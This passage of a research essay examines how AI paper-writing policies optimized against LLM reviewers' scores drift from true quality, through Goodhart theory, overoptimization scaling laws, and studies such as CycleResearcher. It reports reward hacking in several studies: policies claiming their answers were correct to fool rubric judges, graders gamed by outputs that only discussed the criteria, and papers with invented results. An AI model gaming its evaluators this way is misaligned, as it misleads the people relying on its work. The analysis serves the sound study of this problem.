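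The third comes from testing papers revised for one reviewer on the others, which Yang and colleagues did for a subset of their papers.

| Reviewer giving the score | Gain when revised for Sonnet 4 | Gain when revised for Sonnet 4.5 | Gain when revised for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

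Each reviewer's scores rose most for papers revised for that reviewer. If the revisions had only made the papers clearer, it shouldn't matter much which reviewer guided them, so part of the gain seems to come from tailoring a paper to one reviewer's preferences. But the same model revised and reviewed the papers in each matched case, so a preference for familiar text could produce the same pattern. The gains that carried over to other reviewers could reflect either clearer writing or a bias that the models share.

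Measuring how much of the gain is deserved requires expert scores. Different experts would score the original and rewritten versions, so that nobody reads the same paper twice, and they would not be told which version they had. The undeserved part is the LLM reviewer's gain minus the experts' gain. If the LLM reviewer's score rises by 1.2 points and the experts' score rises by 0.3, then 0.9 points are undeserved. Invented content, such as the ablation study in the papers rewritten by Baumann and colleagues, would need a separate check, because the experts might believe it too.

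None of the four rewriting studies reports such a comparison, though it would not need to be very large. Suppose one expert scores each version of a paper, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Then about 110 papers, or 220 expert reviews, would be enough to estimate the average gain in expert scores to within 0.4 points. That would be precise enough to tell whether expert scores rise by most of a 1.21-point gain, the size Yang and colleagues found, but not whether they rise by most of a 0.45-point gain.

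## How does optimization separate a score from quality?

Rewriting experiments show that a reviewer's score can rise while the research stays the same. When optimizing a policy for ever higher scores, quality might rise more slowly than the score, stop rising, or fall. The outcome depends largely on how the reviewer's errors are distributed, and we can infer little about that distribution from a validation study's correlation.

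### Choosing the best of a hundred drafts

Suppose a policy writes 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest reviewer score, as in the best-of-100 test that Weng and colleagues ran on CycleResearcher. Measure score and quality in standard deviations from their averages. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E is the part of quality unrelated to the score and averages zero. Selection uses only the score, so E still averages zero among the selected drafts. The average gain in quality is therefore r times the average gain in score. The highest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the selected draft is about 1.25 standard deviations better than average.

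The gap is wider when measured in points on the review form, because at this correlation only a quarter of a paper's lead in score reflects higher quality. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, best-of-100 selection raises the score by 2.5 points and quality by 0.63 points.

Selecting drafts by a noisy score also selects for errors in the score, so quality improves less than the score does. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart and note that no imperfect measure can avoid it. Ordinary noise makes selection less efficient but not harmful. If the errors are normally distributed, expected quality keeps rising with the score, and choosing the top-scoring draft from 10,000 instead of 100 would raise it by another 0.67 standard deviations.

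### How far selection moves a policy

If Q(x) is the probability that the starting policy writes paper x, and P(x) is the probability after optimization, the KL divergence, the usual measure of optimization pressure, is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

summed over all possible papers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that writes only papers from the top 1 per cent of what it used to write, in the same proportions as before, has moved log 100, or 4.6 nats.

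Best-of-n selection multiplies the probability of a paper at percentile u by about n × uⁿ⁻¹ (with u running from 0 to 1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected papers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Many researchers had used this formula as an exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws.

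The bound is close to the actual divergence when each possible output is improbable, as any particular full paper is, and no two outputs get the same score. LLM reviewers that give whole-number scores produce many ties. If a reviewer gives its top score to one draft in ten, best-of-100 selection is nearly the same as picking a top-scoring draft at random. The divergence is then about log 10, or 2.3 nats, and drawing more drafts has almost no further effect.

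### Rare but very large errors

Selecting for high scores can stop improving quality if the reviewer occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares errors with light and heavy tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x eventually exceeds any exponentially shrinking function of x.

Suppose a draft scores 6 points above average, and quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. If errors have the same distribution, an even split (3 points of quality and 3 of error) is about 8,000 times as likely as average quality with 6 points of error. If the probability of an error instead falls off with the fourth power of its size, average quality with 6 points of error is more than five times as likely as the even split. In this second case, the higher the score, the more likely it is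 that error explains nearly all of the difference from average.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if a score's errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the average quality of outputs above a score threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

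A penalty on KL divergence doesn't prevent optimization from separating a score from quality. Suppose a reviewer overrates one draft in a million by 1,000 points. A policy that writes such drafts 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by 10 points, yet it diverges from the original policy by less than 0.1 nats, which is less than best-of-two selection does. On a scale from 1 to 10, no error can exceed 9 points, so the same policy would gain at most 0.09 points. A bounded score therefore rules out the catastrophic case, as Kwa and colleagues note, and most LLM reviewers use bounded scores.

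Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in existing reward models, by sampling tens of thousands of texts and by searching for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. Using the best string they found 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is good evidence for light tails but not proof, because they could not search all possible texts.

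### A reviewer that misjudges mediocre papers

Errors without heavy tails can also do harm if their size depends on quality. In an example adapted from a footnote by Kwa and colleagues, a reviewer scores every paper exactly right if its quality is more than one standard deviation from the average. For papers nearer the average, it adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality.

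This reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.52 with quality, so it would look slightly better in a validation study than the reviewer in the best-of-100 example. It also does about as well as that reviewer when choosing among four drafts, improving quality by nearly 0.6 standard deviations. With 100 drafts, the improvement drops to about 0.3, compared with 1.3 for a reviewer with the same correlation and ordinary normal errors. This is a Goodhart divergence, because the chosen drafts' scores keep rising while the gain in quality shrinks.

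The cause is the supply of papers. Excellent papers are rare, and mediocre papers with lucky errors are common. Among papers that score at least 4 standard deviations of quality above average, the mediocre ones outnumber the excellent ones by more than 500 to one. However high the threshold, the average quality above it never gets past 1. (Kwa and colleagues state that it tends to 0, but under their assumptions the limit is 1, because the best of the mediocre papers need the least luck.)

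We don't know whether any LLM reviewer makes errors like these. They are plausible because papers near the acceptance threshold are the ones human reviewers disagree about and an LLM might judge least accurately. An overall correlation can't distinguish a reviewer with such errors from a harmless one.

### Training finds papers that selection would miss

Best-of-n selection can only return drafts that the starting policy already writes at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning updates the policy repeatedly, and each update builds on the last, so the distance from the starting policy accumulates. Best-of-n selection would need more than a billion drafts to get as far as a policy that has moved 20 nats from its starting point.

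After enough optimization, the reviewer may be scoring papers unlike any it was validated on. Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure extremal Goodhart, and compare it to a wind gauge that works well until the wind exceeds what it was designed for. Ablations are a sign of care in human-written papers, but they would stop being one if a policy put thirty of them in each paper, most of them invented.

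Training can also break a correlation by acting on its cause. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, students' scores on two tests are correlated, and a teacher then coaches general exam technique. Scores rise on both tests, but the correlation between them probably weakens because exam technique now accounts for less of the difference between students. Confident claims in papers could stop correlating with strong results in the same way, once a policy learns to write confidently regardless of its results.

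Reinforcement learning does have one advantage over selection. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an LLM judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Best-of-n selection rewards noise as readily as quality, because a draft can win with one score that is too high by chance. Training averages over thousands of drafts, so noise that varies at random from one draft to the next mostly cancels. A reviewer's bias rewards the same features every time, so a policy can learn to produce them. Bias therefore matters more in training than noise, even if noise accounts for most of the reviewer's disagreement with experts.

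### Why low average error is no guarantee

Optimizing against a reviewer can lead to a poor result even when the reviewer's average error on a policy's drafts is very small, as in the earlier example of a pattern that added four undeserved points to one draft in a hundred.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a version of this for best-of-n selection. Let ε² be the average squared difference between the reviewer's score and true quality, over drafts from the starting policy. Let regret be the gap in true quality between what selection delivers and what a good comparison policy would deliver. For any ε up to ¼ and any number of drafts n, there are cases in which the regret is at least of the order of

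√(n × ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The comparison policy in these cases is not far from the starting one, so good papers were within reach.

The square root arises because a large but rare scoring error adds little to the average squared error. Suppose one draft in n gets an undeserved bonus of size Δ and the rest are scored correctly. The average squared error is then ε² = Δ²/n, so Δ = √(n × ε²). More often than not, a batch of n drafts will contain at least one with the bonus, and that draft can outscore one that is better by almost Δ.

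This is a worst case. The reviewer with normal errors has a far larger average error but still improves quality at every n. The theorem shows that a low average error alone doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't predict harm in any particular case.

A guarantee needs two further conditions. The first is coverage: the starting policy must already write good papers reasonably often. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by averaging, over the comparison policy's papers, how many times more likely that policy is to write each paper than the starting policy is. This average, the coverage coefficient C, is 100 if the comparison policy writes only the starting policy's best 1 per cent. The second condition is a limit on optimization. For best-of-n selection, the upper bound on regret has one part that shrinks as n grows, because a good draft becomes more likely, and another that grows as √(n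 × ε²). A moderate n balances the two parts, but calculating it requires knowing ε and C.

Huang and colleagues also propose a selection method that keeps regret within about √(C × ε²) however many drafts it draws, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. It penalizes chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare outputs common. They compared the method with best-of-n on school mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answers. As n grew, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of the new method levelled off.

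Validation studies report correlations more often than squared errors, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, have a theorem for that case. If score and quality have correlation r on the starting policy's outputs, then, in standard deviations,

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection without ties, that divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5, the right-hand side is positive up to n = 5 and negative from n = 6 onwards. Even a correlation of 0.9 guarantees no improvement at n = 100. Quality may well improve beyond these points, but the correlation alone can't establish that it does.

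In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot on a small reward model and used a larger one to stand in for true quality. Without any penalty, training lowered the chatbot's score on the larger model from 16.4 to 9.2. The best KL penalty and the best chi-squared penalty prevented this drop, but they raised the score only slightly, to 16.8 and 16.9.

All of these guarantees require errors or correlations measured on the policy's own papers. Validation on human-written papers provides neither, so anyone training a policy against an LLM reviewer would have to collect expert scores on the policy's drafts before the theorems could apply.

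### The over-optimization curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of a Goodhart divergence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

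The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n selection,
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning,

with different values of α and β for each method and reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n formula was a good prediction and not only a good fit. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

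Under that formula, the whole gain in quality disappears at twice the peak value of d, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at n = 100, it would fall back to its starting level at about 5 million drafts. Best-of-n selection is therefore slow to do serious damage, provided the formula still holds at such large n. Training can reach that KL divergence much more easily.

Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peak gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalizing KL divergence during training had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence.

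One of their example questions is what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 replies, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top reply was a sentence about a tornado, which it scored much higher than "A sponge" and the gold model scored much lower. Single questions don't follow the averages closely, however, and on this one the gold score recovered when there were 30,000 replies to choose from.

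Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Reward models' errors seem to be light-tailed. Such errors would not cause a downturn if they were independent of quality, so they probably depend on it. For instance, the features that earn undeserved reward may also make a reply worse. In papers, invented experiments would be such a feature.

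*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

### Newer measurements with LLM judges

A 2026 revision of these scaling laws adds the amount of training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly as

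√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. Once K passes a level set by log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more improvement. More data raises that ceiling very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 raises it by less than 4 per cent. The formula fits experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely, but the gold judge is again a model.

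Other recent work is closer to peer review because an LLM judge grades open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of criteria much like a review form. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions. A panel of three strong models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the rubric to compare its answers with the untrained model's, and preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. But when judges of the same class compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent.

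The judges in that experiment applied the rubric well, so better judges would not have solved the problem. The rubric left out things that mattered, and the policy did worse on those. The judgments made without a rubric may also be biased, and no human experts settled the disagreement.

A rubric can also fail when it includes everything important. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that the usual reward is a weighted average of the criteria, so meeting easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one. With ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails only on correctness scores 0.9, while a correct answer that misses two minor points scores 0.8. An LLM reviewer that averaged ratings for soundness, novelty and presentation would have the same weakness.

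*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a clear case on science questions. One policy first learned to imitate answers that a teacher model had written to satisfy the rubrics, then trained by reinforcement learning on an LLM judge's scores. After 600 steps, a phrase search flagged 75.2 per cent of its answers for referring to the rubric or stating that they were correct or complete. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

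A second policy was prepared differently before reinforcement learning, with the teacher guiding it on answers it had written itself. Only 1.7 per cent of its answers were flagged, and its score fell from 0.894 to 0.889. A policy's earlier training can therefore affect whether it learns to exploit a judge's weakness. The regrading instruction worked because the researchers already knew what to look for, and a policy trained under that instruction might learn to exploit a different weakness.

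The medical and science figures don't show when quality began to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does report a full curve like the one Gao and colleagues found, in which rubric rewards rose and then decayed when policies were tested outside their training distribution.

Creative writing also has no checkable answer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained story-writing policies on LLM judges, with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge fitted to readers' votes on Reddit stories. The paper included no human evaluation, and a limited check with another model as judge was inconclusive, so a claim that the stories improved rests on the gold judge.

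### Why the curves don't carry over to papers

The peak of one of these curves, measured on short replies, can't serve as a stopping point for a policy that writes papers, if only because the curves measure optimization in KL divergence. For a language model, KL divergence adds up over the tokens (the word fragments that it writes one at a time), so an average shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat in a 100-token reply and 100 nats in a 10,000-token paper. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n selection for the same change in reward, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

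The shape of the curve also depends on the reward model. The small models in the 2022 experiments were trained on the gold judge's labels of the policy's own replies, so the first replies they scored during optimization resembled their training data. A typical LLM reviewer is a far larger model, either a general-purpose one given a prompt or one trained on reviews of human-written papers. Its size may make it harder to exploit, but the policy's papers may differ from its training data even before optimization begins. Nobody knows what α and β would be for such a reviewer, or whether the same formulas would fit.

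Gao and colleagues also caution that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can. Current research agents are much more capable and can often infer from a task's instructions what a grader will look for.

The synthetic judge is the hardest part of the 2022 experiments to replace. In those experiments, the gold model's score, computed from a reply's text, defined the reply's true quality. A paper's quality also depends on whether its experiments took place, and neither the LLM reviewer nor a larger LLM used as the gold model can check that from the manuscript. The gold score could therefore keep rising while the share of invented results grew.

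## What happened when a policy was trained on an LLM reviewer's score?

A more direct test than the over-optimization curves would be to train a policy to write papers for an LLM reviewer's score, then have experts read the papers. Weng and colleagues came close to this with CycleResearcher (ICLR 2025), which Wu and colleagues used in their 2026 survey of the field as their example of a paper writer trained on a reviewer's scores.

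### How CycleResearcher learned from its reviewer

Before using the reviewer, Weng and colleagues trained three language models, with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters, to imitate 12,696 papers from major machine learning conferences. Each model receives a list of references with their abstracts, then alternates between outlining and writing, starting with the motivation and main idea and ending with the results and conclusion.

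Training on CycleReviewer's scores then proceeds in rounds:

1. The policy receives the reference lists of recent preprints, which serve as topics. Each round uses a third of the 4,152 topics.
2. It writes three drafts on each topic.
3. CycleReviewer scores each draft.
4. The drafts with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair.
5. Training makes the policy favour the better draft of each pair, and the updated policy writes the drafts for the next round.

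The last step uses Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO). For a draft y of |y| tokens on topic x, SimPO measures how strongly the policy π favours the draft as

s(y) = (β/|y|) × log π(y|x),

which is the average log-probability per token multiplied by a constant β. Dividing by the length keeps a long paper from counting as improbable just because it is long. If w is the better draft and l the worse one, training minimizes

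−log σ(s(w) − s(l) − γ) − λ log π(w|x),

where σ is the logistic function, γ is a target margin and λ is a weight.

The first term falls as the policy favours w more strongly over l. It depends only on the difference between the two, so the policy could lower it while making both drafts less probable. The second term counters this by rewarding a higher probability for w, the better draft. When Weng and colleagues left it out, the policy repeated itself and made serious errors, and its average reviewer score fell to 4.91, below the 5.12 it had before any training on scores. CycleReviewer therefore does penalize writing with these faults.

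SimPO uses only which of the two drafts scored higher, so a pair with scores of 5.0 and 5.1 counts as much as a pair with scores of 4 and 7. As with GRPO, it does no harm if the reviewer is equally lenient on every draft, but a difference that is mostly noise counts as much as a real one.

Weng and colleagues also required the policy to invent all its experimental results, to speed up training. In a separate demonstration, a coding agent ran the experiments for one CycleResearcher paper in six hours on a GPU server, for about $20. At that rate, running the experiments once for three drafts on every topic would cost about $250,000 and take one server eight and a half years.

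Nobody ran the experiments, so the reward could not depend on whether a method worked. Training could still improve the ideas, experimental designs and writing. It could also teach the policy to claim better results, if CycleReviewer gives higher scores to drafts that report larger improvements.

### Selection raised the score more than training did

Reinforcement learning raised the 12-billion-parameter policy's average reviewer score from 5.12 to 5.36. Without the repeated rounds, it reached only 5.21. Weng and colleagues then tried best-of-n selection on the trained policy's drafts, and with 100 drafts the selected papers averaged 7.02. Even the harshest simulated reviewer gave these papers an average of 6.01, above the 5.69 that accepted human-written papers averaged across all the simulated reviewers.

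CycleResearcher is a much better test of selection than of training, because picking the best of 100 drafts produced 1.66 points of the 1.90-point rise (87 per cent), while reinforcement learning produced 0.24. If the drafts' scores are normally distributed, the gain from selection implies a standard deviation of about 0.66, so picking the better of just two drafts would add about 0.37 points, more than reinforcement learning did.

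Imitating published papers also mattered more than reinforcement learning. Before any training on CycleReviewer's scores, the policy's papers already averaged 0.81 points above The AI Scientist's average of 4.31.

### What the experts thought

Three natural language processing researchers, all experienced conference reviewers, each read 20 papers over a week. Ten were best-of-100 papers by CycleResearcher and ten were by The AI Scientist. They saw only the main text, without author information, and followed the ICLR 2024 review guidelines.

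| Papers | CycleReviewer's average score | Human average score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted human-written papers | 5.69 | 6.44 |
| CycleResearcher before reinforcement learning | 5.12 | Not measured |
| CycleResearcher after reinforcement learning | 5.36 | Not measured |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

(The human score for accepted papers comes from ICLR's own reviewers, and the accepted papers that CycleReviewer scored came from several conferences.)

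CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 2.2 points higher than the experts did, and The AI Scientist's papers, which had not been selected using CycleReviewer's scores, 0.7 points higher. A lenient CycleReviewer or three strict experts should produce about the same gap for both sets of papers, so neither alone explains the additional 1.5 points.

CycleReviewer and the experts both scored CycleResearcher's papers higher than The AI Scientist's, CycleReviewer by 2.7 points and the experts by 1.2. But CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted human-written papers, while the experts scored them 1.6 points below the ICLR average for accepted papers and 0.7 points below the average for all submissions.

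ICLR's reviewers, not the three experts, scored the human-written papers, so a difference in strictness could explain part of this reversal. Weng and colleagues had told the experts to look critically at the methods and flag any flaws. But the experts would have to be at least 1.6 points stricter than ICLR's reviewers for strictness to explain the whole reversal.

The experts and CycleReviewer seem to have disagreed more about the papers' contribution than about their presentation, each rated on a scale of 1 to 4. For presentation, the experts gave the selected papers 2.8, slightly above the 2.70 that CycleReviewer gave to unselected drafts. For contribution, the experts gave the selected papers 2.2, while CycleReviewer gave even the unselected drafts 2.60.

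### Did optimization make the papers better?

No expert scored drafts from before the optimization, so the study can't measure a Goodhart divergence directly. But the reviewer score probably rose more than the expert score. CycleReviewer's score rose by 1.90 points from the starting policy to the selected papers. For expert scores to have risen as much, experts would have had to give the starting policy's drafts about 2.9. That is unlikely, because experts gave The AI Scientist 3.6, and CycleReviewer scored the starting policy higher than The AI Scientist.

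Whether quality rose at all is much less clear. It depends on what experts would have given the trained policy's unselected drafts, which CycleReviewer scored at 5.36:

- If CycleReviewer overrated them by 0.7 points, as it did The AI Scientist's papers, experts would have given them about 4.7. Selection then improved them by only 0.1 points.
- If it overrated them by 1.5 points, perhaps because they imitate published papers so well, experts would have given them about 3.9, and selection improved them by 0.9 points.
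- If it did not overrate them, selection made them worse by 0.6 points.

Most of the large gap for selected papers could come from picking drafts that CycleReviewer happened to overrate, so this gap also doesn't prove that the policy exploited a weakness in CycleReviewer. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, about 1.25 of the 1.66 points gained by selection would reflect noise rather than quality. Adding the 0.7-point gap for The AI Scientist's papers gives nearly 2 points, close to the observed 2.2.

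The samples are also small, as each system's expert average is based on 30 ratings. If these are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on the 1.2-point difference between the systems is about 0.8 points, so the order of the two systems is probably right. The margin is wider if all three experts read the same papers, but they may not have, because Weng and colleagues matched papers to each expert's interests. CycleReviewer's averages may also come from different papers than the experts read, in which case some of each gap between its scores and the experts' reflects a difference between papers.

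More basically, the expert scores may overrate CycleResearcher too. The AI Scientist ran its experiments and CycleResearcher invented its results, yet the experts rated CycleResearcher's papers higher for soundness (2.6 versus 2.2). Nothing in the description of the test suggests that the experts knew the results were invented. If they had known and marked the papers down for it, The AI Scientist might well have scored higher.

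### A second reviewer with the same background

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained against a fixed reviewer might learn superficial habits that raise its score. To check, they trained a second reviewer on the ICLR 2024 papers they had held out for testing. It gave CycleResearcher's unselected drafts an average score of 5.29, while CycleReviewer gave them 5.36. They conclude that the policy learned genuine research skills.

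This is weak evidence because both reviewers are versions of Mistral-Large-2 trained on reviews from the same year of the same conference, so they probably share many biases. The second reviewer also didn't score drafts from before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of the 0.24-point gain it would have confirmed. Having the second reviewer score the best-of-100 papers would have been more informative. Even a reviewer with the same biases would not repeat CycleReviewer scores that were high by chance, so the drop from 7.02 would have shown how much of the gain from selection was noise.

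The three policies' scores are some evidence against a strong self-preference, meaning that the reviewer favors text from its own base model. The 123-billion-parameter policy was built on Mistral-Large-2, as the reviewer was, yet it got the lowest average score of the three, 5.15. The 72-billion-parameter policy, built on a Qwen model, got 5.38. A strong self-preference would probably have reversed this order, unless the largest policy's papers were much worse.

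### Research plans graded against a rubric

Other studies train policies on LLM scores for research writing other than full papers. *O-Researcher* (2026) used GRPO to train a model that writes long research reports. Its LLM judge graded comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, but not factual accuracy. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) instead trained graders to evaluate related-work sections and peer reviews against stated criteria. Early versions of these graders tried to exploit the reward by writing responses that discussed only the scoring criteria.

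The most informative human evaluation looked at research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write plans of up to 750 words for pursuing a given research goal. Because these plans don't report results, the model had no opportunity to fabricate them.

For each of 6,872 accepted machine learning papers, a language model wrote a goal and a rubric of requirements that a good plan should meet, and a second model cut the rubric to ten items. The policy wrote a plan from the goal alone. The grader, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, also had the rubric. It counted a requirement as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as giving enough detail and avoiding needless cost. The reward was the share of requirements met, minus a penalty for breaking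 the format or length rules.

Goel and colleagues then had 25 machine learning experts compare plans from the trained policy with plans from the same model before training. Three experts judged each of 100 goals and were allotted 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained policy's plan in 70 per cent of the judgments, with a margin of error of about 5 points. All three experts preferred the trained policy's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's plan for 2. The average expert score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

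Training on an LLM's score can therefore produce gains that experts confirm. But the experts didn't think the plans had improved in every way.

| Criterion | Judgments favouring the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

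The low feasibility result is consistent with an error in the grader. During training, the grader's ratings of the plans' cost and effort improved, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used in the reward, got worse. The policy was learning to write more complicated plans, and the grader did not lower their scores for it.

The overall scores also diverged after about 120 training steps, when the grader's score kept rising but Claude's stopped keeping pace. Goel and colleagues found that later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the grader to score them too highly. They used the version from step 100 in the human study, so experts did not judge any version from after the divergence, and they might have liked those versions less.

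Claude's scores also may not show where expert opinion would have turned. When choosing between whole plans, Claude agreed with the majority of experts only 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, while GPT-5 agreed with them 75 per cent of the time. However, a grader that is poor at judging individual pairs can still detect a broad trend, and the experts did like the version chosen with Claude's help.

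The evidence is thinner outside machine learning because Goel and colleagues had no human experts in other fields. Policies trained on medical papers and on preprints from several sciences also met more of their rubrics' requirements, according to a jury of three stronger models. But when the same models compared whole plans, Claude chose the trained medical policy's plan in only 28.5 per cent of pairs, while GPT-5 chose it in 60.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 69.1 per cent. Claude's judgments had agreed poorly with those of the machine learning experts, so its result here may mean little, but only medical experts could settle whether training improved the plans.

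This grader's task was easier than CycleReviewer's because its rubric came from a paper that had already pursued the goal. The experts rated 84 per cent of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. An LLM reviewer has no comparable rubric for a new paper. The length limit also removed one easy way to raise the score, since plans had grown much longer in early experiments without it.

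### Research ideas and a single researcher's taste

In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 short research ideas on a scale from −2 to 2. For each researcher, Gu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on the reward model's scores. On ideas for requests that were not in the training data, the two reward models ranked 77 and 80 per cent of pairs in the same order as their researcher's ratings.

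The reward had two further safeguards. Before the reward model scored an idea, another model rewrote it in neutral language, so that persuasive wording would not earn points. An LLM quality judge subtracted points for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work, repackaging a known idea or proposing a study that would be hard to carry out.

Each researcher then compared ideas from their own policy with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. One preferred the policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. A policy no better than GPT-4.1 would win at least 36 of the 60 pairs about 8 per cent of the time. Even a real advantage wouldn't show that training caused it, because neither researcher compared the trained policy with the untrained one.

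Only an LLM made that comparison. Gu and colleagues had also trained policies on the preferences of three LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra preferred the ideas from its trained policy to those from the untrained model in 60 of 76 pairs. It preferred them by the same margin when the reward model picked the best of eight ideas from the untrained model. Unlike in CycleResearcher, training achieved more here than selecting from a small number of outputs.

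The safeguards seem to have mattered a lot. Gu and colleagues trained other versions of Terra's policy, each without one part of the reward, and used Terra to compare them with the full version.

| Part left out | Pairs won against the full version |
|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | 31 of 76 |
| Reward model for Terra's taste | 25 of 76 |
| Quality judge | 7 of 76 |

The policy without the quality judge learned from a reward model that ordered 77 per cent of Terra's pairs correctly. Yet Terra strongly preferred the full version's ideas to this policy's, and this policy did worse against the full version than the policy that had no information about Terra's preferences. We would expect this if the policy found ideas that the reward model overrated, but it isn't proof, because the quality judge also supplies useful information of its own, and Terra did not compare this policy with the untrained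 model.

Reward models trained on the three LLMs' ratings also predicted the two researchers' preferences poorly. They ordered 54 to 67 per cent of the first researcher's pairs correctly, and 46 to 62 per cent of the second's. A reward model trained on the other researcher's ratings ordered about 75 per cent correctly in both cases. Part of the difference may be because the LLM-trained models also read a literature review. Still, a policy trained to score well with one of these LLMs would have learned little about what either researcher wanted.

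## How can transfer be tested and improved?

Weng and colleagues came closest to testing transfer on optimized papers, but the only CycleResearcher papers their experts read had been chosen by best-of-100 selection. Measuring how optimization affects a reviewer's accuracy would require the same experts to score papers from before, during and after optimization, along with some human-written ones.

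### A test on the policy's own papers

Testers should start by writing down what the reviewer's score is supposed to measure. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica Hullman separates integrity checks, which look for problems like plagiarism and fake citations, from checks that treat signals like statistical significance or successful replication as measures of scientific quality. Researchers disagree about how well those signals track quality, and authors produce more of them once reviews reward them. Some critics want to keep AI out of reviewing until there are signals that authors can't game. Hullman replies that authors can game any automated check that steers attention. She wants developers of AI review tools to state explicitly which quality they care about, how the signal reflects it, and what decision depends on it.

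For a reviewer that supplies a reward, the assumption might be that its scores put the current policy's drafts on a topic in roughly the order that experts would. Testers can check this directly:

1. Save the policy before training and at several later checkpoints, chosen in advance. For best-of-n selection, use several values of n instead.
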